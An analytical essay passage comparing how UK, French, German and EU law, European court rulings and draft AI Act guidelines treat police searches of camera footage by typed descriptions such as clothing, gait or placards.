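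The speed of technical change is a fair argument for layered rules, since free-text search went on sale within about a year of its first working versions. But moving thresholds into codes and ministerial instruments gives legislators less control over them. Parliament can generally approve or reject a minister's instrument but not amend it. If officials write a code that classes searches for clothing as low risk, they will have done the balancing in advance, and the argument that elected members weighed everyone's interests no longer applies.

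### What the government decided

The government responded to the consultation on 4 November 2026 by promising a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", with specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies that use them. A new independent body will replace the existing overseers. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that this body could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and that police and private businesses will each have their own legal code.

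The same announcement contains one fairly definite threshold. Police use of facial recognition must be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the department explains to mean that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. The rule makes sense for a van scanning a live crowd, but it would do little to restrain searches of recorded footage. Officers could meet it whenever a suspect had fled through a city centre, because the suspect was almost certainly present in some area with cameras.

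Legislation has been slower. The King's Speech, in which the government announces its bills, was in May 2026, but six months later the new rules had still not reached Parliament. The government plans to put them in a Police Reform Bill, and on 17 November Webster was still looking forward to seeing it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the plans but asks what the measures of necessity and proportionality will be, who will judge individual applications, and what will go into the Act and what into the code. The middle position is meant to answer most of these questions.

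Whether the law will cover clothing search depends on a bill that nobody outside government had seen by then. The consultation's phrase "similar technologies" included object recognition as a candidate. Webster's statement suggests that Parliament will be able to add technologies later, so clothing search could begin outside the law and be added afterwards. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework will extend to certain safeguarding work, which would presumably include a search for a missing child. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced on 25 November that its MPs would examine how police forces use new technologies and whether these deliver the expected benefits.

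### France's eight events

France set much tighter limits. Its law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed, as an experiment, software that scans camera feeds in real time for "predetermined events". A government decree that August listed eight: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding, and fire.

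The law set other limits besides the list. Police and transport operators could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use. The software could only draw an operator's attention to something. It could not use facial recognition or process biometric data, and it could not link its findings automatically with other personal data.

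This is an impressive example of balancing in advance. Anyone can read the list and know what the cameras are used to detect, and none of the eight events depends on who a person is. But the software was not very good at detecting several of them. The committee that evaluated the experiment reported in January 2025 that results varied widely, with fairly good detection of people in forbidden areas and poor detection of abandoned objects.

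The experiment ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it in a law on transport security, but in April the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government then put the experiment into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of 31 December 2027.

Legislators had regulated only part of what French police do with video, because the list applies only to live detection. Investigators were also using BriefCam, the program that Cumbria tried, to search recordings after a crime. In December 2024 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, treated such software as covered by older rules on criminal investigations, though it gave the interior ministry formal notice to bring its use into compliance. A detective could therefore use software to look for a red jacket in a recording of a concert,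 even though the law would not let a camera operator do so during the event.

### German laws since 2023

German states have mostly based their thresholds on danger. Hesse rewrote its law on automated data analysis in the summer of 2023, after the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment that year on police databases. Bavaria passed such a law in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in November 2025. Such laws specify how serious a danger must be before police may run an analysis, and they limit which stored data the analysis can use.

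A few states have also legislated for cameras. Since December 2024, Hesse has let police run software on public camera footage to look for weapons, movements that suggest a crime and, in certain grave situations, the faces of particular people. Berlin followed in December 2025 with a package that includes software for detecting suspicious behaviour. Weapons resemble an item on the French list, but "movements that suggest a crime" is a different kind of target because somebody still has to decide which movements those are. In practice, whoever trains the software makes much of that decision.

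Hesse's data analysis law probably comes closest to authorising video search by appearance, if the Chaos Computer Club is right about how much its wording allows. In that case, the law permits these searches through broad wording, and legislators did not have to consider whether searching for a tattoo needs a higher threshold than searching for a van.

A more basic limit comes from Germany's division of powers. State police laws mainly govern the prevention of danger, while federal law governs the investigation of crimes that have already happened. Most searches of recorded footage are for investigating past crimes. An officer in Frankfurt who wants to find yesterday's robber by his red jacket needs authority under the federal code of criminal procedure, and the graded thresholds in Hesse's police law neither authorize nor restrict her search.

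### The five queries under each design

The designs give quite different answers to the same searches:

| Query | Home Office class | Definition by Oswald and colleagues | Nearest event on the French list |
|---|---|---|---|
| White van with a ladder | Object recognition | Covered as a possession | Vehicle in a forbidden area |
| Red jacket and rucksack | Object recognition | Covered as clothing | None |
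| Man with a limp | Probably inferential | Covered as bodily information | Person on the ground after a fall |
| People with protest placards | Object recognition | Covered as a possession | Overcrowding, but not at political marches |
| "Find this person again" | Biometric if it uses the face, otherwise unclear | Covered whatever the software compares | None |

The French law permits none of the five searches. That makes it the safest design for passers-by, but it would also have stopped police from searching footage for the missing girl in the green coat.

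The Home Office's classes handle the placard search worst. A placard is an object, so a query that produces a register of people's political opinions would fall in the same class as the search for the van, and the department did not promise a proportionality test for that class. In a separate discussion of protests, the consultation suggests that a violent assault in the crowd might justify using facial recognition on the footage, and says the technology should not discourage people from demonstrating. But that safeguard depends on someone noticing that an object search is also a protest search.

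The search "find this person again" raises a different problem. An embedding of a whole person combines the coat, build, hair and perhaps the face into one list of numbers, so the officer cannot tell which of them produced a match. A legal distinction between biometric technology and object recognition is hard to apply to a single model that does both at once.

The German danger thresholds hardly distinguish between the two queries. If police have specific facts about a planned attack, searching for the van and searching for the marchers' placards both meet the threshold, and otherwise neither does. It is sensible to consider the gravity of the danger, but that alone is not enough to distinguish the two searches.

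### Why permitted targets do not survive a text box

A list like the French one works because the software, like the older preset searches, finds only what engineers built it to find. With an index of embeddings, a list has to restrict the words people can use to search.

Suppose a law permitted searches only for clothing, vehicles and bags. In the winter of 2018–19, hundreds of thousands of French protesters wore the yellow high-visibility vests that drivers have to carry in their cars. A search for "person in a yellow vest" would have complied with this law and returned a list of government critics, along with some road workers. A search for headscarves would also comply, and it would list many Muslim women.

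The choice of footage can also make a harmlessly worded query intrusive. An officer who searches for white vans on a ring road learns about traffic. If she runs the same query on footage from a camera opposite a mosque at midday on Friday, she learns which van drivers probably worship there. A legislator who had classified the query as low risk would have been wrong about the second search.

Drafters could instead base the thresholds on things that don't change with the wording of an officer's query. They could require that the description come from a report of a particular crime or a missing person. They could limit the cameras and hours searched, for example to the 64 hours of footage that one officer could review in a day, and require a senior officer's approval for anything larger. Following one person across several days could need independent approval, whether the software tracked the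 person by face or by coat. Drafters could also include the ban on searching by politics or religion, with its exception for one described person, and extend it to health.

Under rules like these, a detective could search for the van and the red jacket after a robbery, within the limit on hours. She would need approval to track the same person over a month. The general search for placards would be unlawful. If a witness said the robber limped, the detective could search for a limp, but the results would include other men who limp, and no rule about the purpose of a search can prevent that.

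The ban is the hardest rule to enforce because it depends on what the officer wants to know. The software can count the cameras and hours in a search and refuse one that exceeds the limits. It cannot determine whether an officer searching for "yellow vest" is looking for one attacker or for members of a protest movement, so it has to rely on the reason the officer types in.

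## How European courts have weighed cameras, stored records and searches

Judges will test the thresholds legislators set, and European judges were ruling on cameras and stored records long before officers could search footage by typing a description. The two international courts that matter most are the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The Strasbourg court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, which English judges also apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. The Luxembourg court interprets EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights. In several of their leading cases, the outcome depended on what the authorities could do with a record once they had it, though none concerned a typed search of street footage.

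### Footage of a man in Brentwood

In August 1995 Geoffrey Peck, who was suffering from depression, tried to take his own life on the high street in Brentwood, Essex. A council camera operator saw only a man with a knife and called the police, who took the knife and got him medical help. The council then gave stills and footage to the press to show how useful its cameras were. According to *Case of Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the footage appeared on a local news programme with an average audience of 350,000 and a BBC series with an average audience of 9.2 million. The broadcasters masked his face poorly, and the BBC's trailers did not mask it at all, so friends and neighbours recognised him.

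The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 8. The judges accepted that watching a street through a camera that records nothing does not intrude on private life, but thought that a systematic or permanent record might. Peck complained only about the release of the footage, so they did not have to decide whether recording him was itself an intrusion. The release was a serious intrusion because of the size of the audience. 5RB's *Peck v United Kingdom*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers, reports the finding that people saw his actions to an extent that "far exceeded any exposure to a passer-by". The council could have asked for his consent or made sure nobody could recognise him, so the release was disproportionate.

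*Peck* undermines the argument that people have no privacy left to lose in lawfully recorded public events, because the intrusion came from what the council later did with the footage. But the council's disclosure reached millions of viewers, while an officer who runs a query shows strangers' pictures only to herself and perhaps a few colleagues. The ruling therefore doesn't suggest that a query is a grave intrusion.

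*Perry v. the United Kingdom*, also decided in 2003, concerned a robbery suspect who had failed to attend several identification parades. Police adjusted an ordinary security camera at a station to get a clear view of him, brought him there, and edited the footage into a video with clips of eleven volunteers. The court held that the normal use of security cameras raises no problem under Article 8, but that this use went beyond what the man could have expected. It found a breach because the police had not followed their own code of practice.

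On this reasoning, using an ordinary camera for an unexpected purpose can intrude on privacy even when the camera is in plain sight. Searching a month of street recordings for a man with a limp is arguably such a use. But a test based on expectations gives less protection over time, because once everybody knows that police can search footage by description, a passer-by can hardly call such a search unexpected.

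### Records that reveal more later

In S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom (2008), South Yorkshire Police had kept the fingerprints, DNA samples and DNA profiles of two people without convictions. One was a boy arrested at eleven and later acquitted of attempted robbery. The other was a man whose partner had accused him of harassment. Prosecutors dropped his case after the couple reconciled. English law let police keep this material indefinitely.

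All seventeen judges found a breach of Article 8. They held that storing data about someone's private life is an intrusion even if nobody uses the data later. Judge Davis took the opposite approach in Norfolk, finding that photographs nobody had consulted revealed nothing.

The government argued that a DNA profile is only a string of numbers that means nothing without a computer. The judges replied that the coded form made no difference, because automated processing let police learn more than a person's identity. Police had, for example, searched the database for relatives of an unknown offender. The judges also considered that advances in genetics and computing might affect privacy in ways nobody could yet foresee.

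Like the DNA profiles in S. and Marper, a video index consists of numbers that only a computer can interpret, and police can use it for searches that nobody had in mind when the camera recorded the footage. The case is therefore the most helpful Strasbourg ruling for somebody who objects to the index itself. But DNA lasts for life and police had linked each profile to a name, while the embedding of a red jacket belongs to an unnamed person and disappears after 30 days if the city deletes it along with the footage. The judges objected above all to a "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep profiles that took no account of the gravity of the offence, the suspect's age or the acquittal, and that had no time limit. A city that deletes its index every month avoids the objection about time limits but not the one about indiscriminate retention.

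John Catt, a peace campaigner, regularly attended demonstrations outside an arms manufacturer in Brighton. Some involved serious disorder, but he took no part in it. Police recorded his attendance in a database on "domestic extremism". In 2015 the UK Supreme Court found this lawful, largely because he had demonstrated in public. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because records that reveal political opinions need stronger protection and the police had no firm limit on how long they kept his.

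The Catt ruling best fits a search for people carrying placards. Catt attended demonstrations in public, and the court still found the police record of his attendance disproportionate. The police notes contained his name, whereas a placard search returns faces without names. That difference disappears if officers save the results and identify people from them.

### The four stages of bulk interception

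After Edward Snowden's disclosures, campaign groups and journalists complained about how British intelligence agencies intercepted international communications in bulk. Bulk interception resembles searching bulk footage because, in both cases, a machine collects material about everyone and software picks out the small part that an analyst reviews.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Strasbourg court divided bulk interception into four stages. The agency first intercepts communications and keeps them for a time. Software then searches them for selectors, such as an email address. Analysts examine the matches, and finally the agency keeps, uses or shares the results. The court held that the intrusion increases at each stage. It is not especially significant when messages are intercepted and discarded at once, but becomes most serious when an analyst studies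 material about a particular person.

In 2018, a smaller panel of the same court said that a search is an intrusion of its own. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that the 2021 judgment no longer describes access to the data as "a separate and further interference". A police lawyer could use that change to argue that a query adds no new intrusion. However, the same judgment requires the state to assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, including when selectors are applied, so an officer would still have to justify a query even if it counted as part of a larger intrusion.

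The stages fit video search fairly well. The camera and the index correspond to interception, the query to the selectors, the officer's look at the stills to the analyst's work, and the saved clips to the final product. The first stage is more intrusive for video, however. The court considered interception mildly intrusive partly because the agency quickly discarded most of the material, while a city's index keeps records of every passer-by for the full month.

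The judges accepted bulk interception in principle, which disappointed many of the people who had brought the case. But they found that the British system lacked three safeguards:

- A minister approved the warrants, and the court wanted somebody independent of the government to do it.
- Applications for warrants did not state the categories of selectors that analysts would use.
- Analysts could use selectors linked to a particular individual without prior approval inside the agency.

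The court asked for outside approval of categories of selectors in advance, with a recorded reason and an internal check for every selector that pointed to an identifiable person. It did not ask for outside approval of each selector, because it accepted that this might not be practical.

The Strasbourg court's safeguards for the bulk interception of messages are probably the best existing model for video search. A judge or regulator could approve searches for vehicles and clothing as categories, and a second officer could check each request to "find this person again". Approval by category has a weakness, because a search for yellow vests counts as a search for clothing but can be used to find critics of the government. It is also uncertain whether the court would require as much for footage of a public street, where people expect less privacy than in their messages.

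### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist, Konstantin Kotov, holding a protest banner. According to *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service, and identified him within days. They arrested him at a station a week after the journey, and he says they told him that facial recognition cameras had found him. A court fined him about 283 euros for failing to give notice of a demonstration with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

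The Strasbourg court found breaches of privacy and of freedom of expression. It considered facial recognition highly intrusive, so it required a strong justification, and the strongest for live use. The Russian authorities had very little justification, because Glukhin had protested alone and peacefully, the offence was minor, and Russian law set hardly any limits on the technology. The judges also thought that using facial recognition on peaceful protesters could discourage others from demonstrating.

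He had trouble proving that police had used the technology because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell the person concerned (European Court of Human Rights, 2023, press release). The judges inferred that police had used it from how quickly they found him and from reports of similar cases. Russia had stopped communicating with the court in March 2022, so it did not defend the system in detail.

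For part of their work, police requested 20 minutes of ordinary footage from each of 22 cameras at one station, watched it and took stills. One person can watch those 7 hours and 20 minutes of video in a working day, so a software search of the same recordings might have qualified for the German court's lightest level of justification.

Police could also have searched for "man carrying a cardboard figure" and then asked the software for more sightings of the same person, without using his face. The Strasbourg judges' concern about biometric data would not have applied to the first search, and perhaps not to the second if the software matched only his clothes and build. Their objections to pursuing a peaceful protester for a trivial offence would have applied to both. The court would therefore probably find a breach in such a case too, though its reasoning would support that finding less strongly.

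Cocito (2024) stresses that the court in *Glukhin v. Russia* did not consider facial recognition incompatible with fundamental rights in itself. States with detailed rules and real safeguards may still use it. A government defending video search would point to this part of the judgment.

### Airline bookings and illegal downloads

The Luxembourg court has come closest to examining how searches work. EU law requires airlines to give the authorities their booking records, including names, routes, payment details and luggage. Software checks every passenger against police databases and "pre-determined criteria", which describe suspicious patterns of travel. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that put these rules into effect.

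In Ligue des droits humains (2022), the Court of Justice considered the intrusion serious because the system continuously screens air passengers whom nobody suspects. It upheld the EU rules on passenger records, but only by interpreting them narrowly. Authorities may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. A human must review every match, and the Court noted that at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been matched wrongly. Authorities may keep everybody's records for six months, but after that only those of passengers with some objective connection to a risk.

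The court also ruled that officers who want to look somebody up after the initial screening need new circumstances that justify it, and that a court or independent authority must approve the request first unless the matter is urgent. Consulting the data needed its own justification even though the airline had collected it lawfully and the state was storing it lawfully. This is the clearest support in European case law for judging a query separately from the recording.

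Like the German judges, they were wary of self-learning systems, and they excluded those that change their criteria without human intervention or review. A passenger who could not find out why such a system had selected her would struggle to go to court. Free-text search probably complies with this rule, since queries do not normally change the model, but it fits much less well with the idea of criteria fixed in advance. The court assumed that somebody would draft the criteria, check them for discrimination and review them regularly, but an officer using free-text search makes up a new criterion with each query.

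That may not matter much for the red jacket search, because a detective with a witness's description is more like an official who consults stored records for a specific reason. It matters more for the placard search or for a request to point out anything unusual, where the software sorts through everybody even though there is no suspect, as it does with airline passengers.

In La Quadrature du Net (C-470/21, 2024), the Court of Justice considered a much milder intrusion. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people who shared films and music illegally, and a French agency asked internet providers for the names behind the addresses. The agency sent warnings and could then refer repeat offenders to a prosecutor. The court had previously allowed general retention of IP addresses only for fighting serious crime and protecting national security. It now allowed this for ordinary offences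 as well, if providers kept the different kinds of data strictly apart.

The separation was decisive because an address by itself shows little, but combined with browsing history and location it can reveal most of someone's life. If the provider keeps these records separate so that officials can obtain only a name, officials learn who shared a file and not much else. The court also required an independent check, which a program could not carry out alone, before the agency linked the same person to shared files for a third time, because by then the files' titles might reveal something intimate.

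A city could copy part of this design by letting officers search for a jacket on one camera but requiring outside approval before the software links sightings from different cameras. Strict separation inside the index is harder when one embedding covers the whole person, because the city would need separate models for separate features and a way to prevent officers from combining the results. The ruling also concerned identity data that officials used for one narrow purpose, whereas officers could search a video archive to answer almost any question.

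### Faces in Cardiff and London

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful because the rules left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One policy allowed them to add anyone "where intelligence is required". The force had scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had passed the cameras twice, once in a shopping street and once at a protest outside an arms fair.

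The judges considered facial recognition more intrusive than the stored notes in Catt and less intrusive than the stored DNA in S. and Marper, both Strasbourg cases. They distinguished it from ordinary CCTV because the technology was new, it processed images of large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police, the law classed the data as sensitive, and the processing was automatic. A search for a red jacket shares all of these features except the sensitive data, which suggests that it belongs somewhat closer to Catt than facial recognition does.

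They also called it a "crucial" safeguard that the system almost immediately deleted the data of everyone who didn't match, before any human saw it. A searchable archive, by contrast, has to keep data on people who match nothing today, because they may match a later query.

Police lawyers are most likely to cite the passage on proportionality. Bridges argued that the court should weigh the effect on everybody the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible and did not become weightier because others had experienced it too. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote. This reasoning weakens campaigners' argument that small losses add up.

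The passage is weaker authority than it looks, because the court had already found the system unlawful and did not need to decide the point. It was also considering two specific deployments, and it accepted that a challenge to a general policy or a statute might require judges to weigh the effect on everyone. Finally, the effect on Bridges was negligible because no officer saw his data and the system discarded it, whereas a detective who searches footage for a red jacket sees the people in the results.

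The next major case began in London, where facial recognition near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people, for his brother in February 2024. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, went to court. The Metropolitan Police rewrote their policy and settled his claim about the earlier policy, so the hearing was about the new one.

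On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on facial recognition in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The policy limits its use to crime and missing-person hotspots, security operations, and places where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. It also restricts who can go on a watchlist and requires a senior officer to find each deployment proportionate. The judges considered that these rules together prevented arbitrary decisions.

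The judges did not decide whether the policy itself was proportionate, because the claimants chose not to argue that. Page (2026) observes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow approach left significant questions unanswered. It also meant that the judges treated an officer's proportionality assessment as a safeguard without examining how well officers carry it out. They agreed that police had probably used some watchlists of identical size in more than one place, but said this concerned how police applied the policy, not whether the policy was clear enough.

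Under the London policy, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, which runs against the Court of Appeal's remark about multiplication in Bridges. Police officers in London therefore have to take the number of people affected into account, even though the court was reluctant to do so.

The High Court also reasoned that adding names to a watchlist does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by, provided the list could lead police to somebody. The cameras scan the same faces however long the list is. A city could make the same argument about its index, since the software has already analysed everybody and another query does not affect people it does not find. But a longer list creates more chances of a false match, and each new query can bring up different strangers for an officer to inspect. The reasoning therefore holds only for people who never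 appear in the results, and that group shrinks with every free-text search of a month's footage.

The claimants asked the judges to consider that police might link facial recognition to ordinary CCTV, but the judges declined because this would involve "speculation". This seems to depart from S. and Marper, where the Strasbourg judges gave weight to unforeseeable future uses of stored DNA. A court could reconcile the two by saying that the British police already held the DNA, while the linked London network did not yet exist. A searchable archive is closer to the DNA, because police already have both the footage and the software, and only their future queries are unknown.

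Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, planned to use AI more to analyse CCTV footage. The April ruling did not decide whether this would be lawful. On the day of the judgment, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants would appeal.

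### The factors that recur

These courts use different terms but consider much the same factors. The table applies those factors to a search of the whole 30-day archive for a robber in a red jacket.

| Factor | Rulings that relied on it | Effect in the red jacket search |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uninvolved people | Ligue des droits humains, Bridges | Heavy, since the index covers everyone who passed |
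| How long data on them is kept | S. and Marper, Catt, Ligue des droits humains, Bridges | Moderate at 30 days |
| Data unique to a person's body | S. and Marper, Glukhin, Bridges | Light if the software compares only clothes |
| What the results reveal | Catt, Glukhin | Light for a jacket, heavy for a placard |
| Linking into a fuller picture of someone's life | Big Brother Watch, La Quadrature du Net | Light until officers follow one person across cameras |
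| Who sees the images | Peck, Bridges | Moderate, since officers look at strangers |
| Use beyond what people could expect | Perry | Unclear |
| Seriousness of the offence | Glukhin, Ligue des droits humains | Favours the police in a violent robbery |
| How much is left to the officer | Bridges, Big Brother Watch, Thompson and Carlo | Heavy if she may type anything |

Most of these factors apply even though the query names nobody. The main exception is the uniqueness of bodily data, which weighed heavily in the facial recognition cases. English judges have held that police do not intrude on Article 8 rights merely by photographing someone in the street, but that facial recognition does intrude because software extracts data that identifies the person. A clothing search lies between the two because the software extracts data about every passer-by, but the data may fit many other people.

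No leading ruling settles whether indexing footage is an intrusion. The reasoning in *Peck* and *S. and Marper* suggests that it is, because the index is a systematic record and storing personal data can itself be an intrusion. A court could still consider the intrusion slight, and then English police might not need a new statute. The High Court accepted in April that the common law lets police make reasonable use of photographs and CCTV, even when the pictures show people they do not want to arrest. Police need specific legislation only for physically intrusive methods such as taking DNA or entering a home. But they would still need published rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary searches.

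Those rules would be difficult to write. The Court of Appeal's question about who can be on a watchlist has no obvious answer when officers have only a description, because a policy cannot then name the people they may look for. Judges might instead accept a rule about where the description must come from, but no reported English case has tested this.

These courts also have not decided how to add up the intrusion from many small queries. In Bridges, the judges left room to weigh the effect on everyone when the challenge is to a general policy. In La Quadrature du Net, the intrusion increased each time officials linked the same person to another file, so the court added it up for each person, not across the crowd. That approach would protect someone whom police searched for repeatedly, but not a marcher who appeared once in each of fifty searches by fifty different officers.

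French judges have come closest to ruling on searchable video. In January 2025, after a challenge by La Quadrature du Net, the administrative court in Grenoble found that the town of Moirans had unlawfully used the video-search software BriefCam. The ruling comes from a lower court and concerns one town, and BriefCam's filters, such as clothing colour, allow narrower searches than free text does.

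In practice, someone who wants to challenge a typed query must first learn that police ran it. Glukhin knew that police had found him because they arrested him, but someone whose picture came up in a search for red jackets, and whom the detective then ruled out, might not know about the search.

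## Whether the EU AI Act covers video search by description

A passer-by may never learn that her picture came up in a search, but rules that bind the software's maker and the police in advance protect her anyway. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, contains such rules. It bans a handful of uses, allows high-risk systems subject to duties on testing, documentation, human oversight and registration, and places few duties on most other systems.

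For street cameras, the most important category in the Act is remote biometric identification (RBI), which roughly means recognising people by their bodies without their help, usually by face recognition. If a typed search for a man in a red jacket counted as RBI, the vendor would have to meet all the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and police would sometimes need outside approval to run the search. If it doesn't count, data protection law and national police law govern the search almost entirely.

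The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gave its view on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which contain dozens of examples, several of them about searching camera footage. The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final. Only the EU Court of Justice can give authoritative interpretations of the Act, according to the general part of the same package, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). But vendors and regulators will probably follow the Commission until a court disagrees with it.

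### Four conditions for RBI

The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page add up to four conditions. An AI system carries out RBI only if it meets all of them:

- It uses biometric data.
- Its purpose is to establish a person's identity.
- The person takes no active part, and is typically at a distance.
- It compares the person's biometric data with biometric data in a reference database.

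The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It deliberately omits the requirement in EU data protection law that the data allow or confirm unique identification, so a way of walking can count even if many people share it. Recital 15, in the Act's explanatory preamble, names body shape, gait and posture alongside the face (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

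Police can identify someone without learning their name. The Commission accepts that they do so when they find that an unknown burglar's face matches traces from earlier crime scenes. Elsewhere in the draft, however, it excludes software that merely links criminal cases through biometric samples. These positions are hard to reconcile, because matching a burglar to earlier scenes links cases. The conflict matters for person re-identification, which connects sightings of an unnamed person.

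Street cameras easily meet the third condition. To be active participants, people would have to present themselves to a sensor on purpose, as passengers do at a biometric ticket gate. A sign warning them about the software is not enough.

The fourth condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since a reference database may hold the data of a single person. The Commission adds that the software must compare the sample with every record in the database that contains biometric references. Taken literally, this would let a vendor escape the definition by first narrowing each search to certain cameras and hours, as Verkada does. That can hardly be the intention, because under another recital, police are to limit such searches in place and time.

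### A red scarf and a body outline

The European Commission treats searches by clothing as plainly outside the definition. Its example is software that follows a person with a red scarf or a blue jacket, which in its view uses no biometric data. The same goes for searches for logos, bags and weapons. Software that finds a vehicle by its number plate, make, shape or colour is also outside the definition, even when police are looking for the driver.

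In another of the Commission's examples, police track a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by the colour of his clothes and the outline of his body. The Commission also treats this as outside RBI, provided the software does not extract or match biometric features. An outline is a feature of the body, though, and Recital 15 includes body shape among such features. The Commission does count a search as RBI if it uses a combination of face, height, frame, hair or eye colour and gait that allows police to pick out one individual.

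A person's frame and outline are nearly the same thing, so the examples must differ in how distinctive the whole combination is. This makes sense for identification, which requires singling somebody out. But the Commission does not say how distinctive the combination has to be. A grey coat and a stocky build fit dozens of people in a crowded station but may fit only one on an empty street at four in the morning.

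The proviso about not matching biometric features is also difficult to apply to embeddings. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first reflecting clothes and the second the body. A still of the suspect has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A stranger in a similar jacket has (0.96, 0.28), so he scores

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94

The jacket contributes most of the score, but the body contributes some of it. In a real embedding, no number has to represent the jacket alone, so nobody can split the score into a jacket part and a body part. A vendor that says its software ignores bodies may not know whether it does.

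It could test this by filming the same people in several different coats, and different people in the same coat, and checking whether the software still matches the right person. If the software does so more often than chance, it is matching something about the body. The Commission assumes the answer in its example.

### Describing a body in words

Witnesses usually describe more than a suspect's clothes. The Commission gives the hypothetical example of a suspect whom witnesses describe as a skinny woman in her mid-thirties, 160 to 165 cm tall, with light skin, dark hair and brown eyes. Software that filters footage for people matching this description analyses their bodies but does not create a template that could identify any of them. The Commission therefore treats this as biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups based on their biometric data.

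Biometric categorisation is high-risk only when the software infers a sensitive characteristic from biometric data. The Commission takes its list of these from data protection law: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, genetic and identifying biometric data, sex life and sexual orientation. Height, hair colour, age and gender are not on the list, so the search for the woman would usually not be subject to the high-risk duties. It is less clear whether her light skin counts as a sensitive characteristic, and the Commission includes that detail without comment.

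A search for a man with a limp fits the high-risk category much better. Gait is a form of biometric data, and a limp can reveal illness or injury. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is software that records how patients walk and infers the stage of a disease. A vendor could reply that its software only finds a visible movement and infers nothing about health. The Act makes that distinction for emotion recognition, which excludes merely detecting a smile or a gesture, but not for categorisation.

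The category has a large gap because clothes and accessories do not count as biometric data. The Commission's list of accessories includes scarves, hats and crosses, so a search for everyone who wears a cross would not be biometric categorisation, even though it would produce a rough list of Christians. The same reasoning excludes a search for people carrying protest placards, which can reveal their politics, although the Act does protect people from software that guesses their politics from their faces.

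### When the query is a picture

A "find this person again" search starts from a still image. If the software compares faces, it clearly uses biometric data, and the people in the footage take no active part. It is less clear whether a city's index can be the "reference database", because that phrase suggests a file of known people, such as a watchlist, while the index holds images of unidentified people labelled with a camera number and time instead of a name.

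Three passages in the draft suggest that an index of video footage can be a reference database. In one example, the European Commission treats indexed pictures taken from the internet as a reference database for identifying a person on CCTV. In another, it describes searches with a biometric sample "within reference databases", which it says include public and private video surveillance systems. It also accepts that a single photograph of a suspect could be the reference database when police compare it with footage. On that view, it makes no difference whether the officer's still is the sample and the city's index is the database, or the other way round.

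The broad reading is probably right that an index of a whole city's faces is a reference database. The best remaining objection is that an indexed picture from the internet often appears beside a name or an account, whereas a crop from a street camera shows only where somebody was. But the Act treats finding a suspect's location as a use of RBI, since that is one of the purposes for which police may exceptionally use it live. The Commission concludes from this that tracking a person by face is biometric identification as long as the software compares the face with stored data.

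Software that compares whole bodies is harder to classify, and much may depend on how developers trained it. Models made for person re-identification learn to give similar numbers to pictures of the same person and different numbers to pictures of different people, so it would be odd to say that they don't recognise individuals. A general model like CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so a vendor could argue more plausibly that it compares appearances and detects resemblance between bodies only as a side effect.

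### Footage from a crime scene

The Commission makes an exception for software that helps police work out what happened at a crime scene. Officers gather CCTV recordings, witnesses' videos and other material, and the software groups or follows the people and objects in this material, possibly by face, tattoo or birthmark. The Commission does not regard this as RBI, even if the software compares faces, because police use only what it calls a closed dataset, meaning material with a direct link to the scene, and do not match anyone against outside databases.

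The exception is hard to reconcile with Recital 95, under which police should run RBI on recordings only with "a closed data set of legally acquired video footage". If using RBI properly requires a closed set, then having a closed set cannot be the reason a search doesn't count as RBI.

The Commission's other examples suggest that the purpose of an analysis determines whether it counts as RBI. Police who analyse footage from around the scene to find out where a particular suspect came from or went are using RBI and need approval, but they are not using RBI if they study the same footage to understand the movements of everyone present. Detectives usually want to know both, because the suspect's arrival and escape are a large part of what happened.

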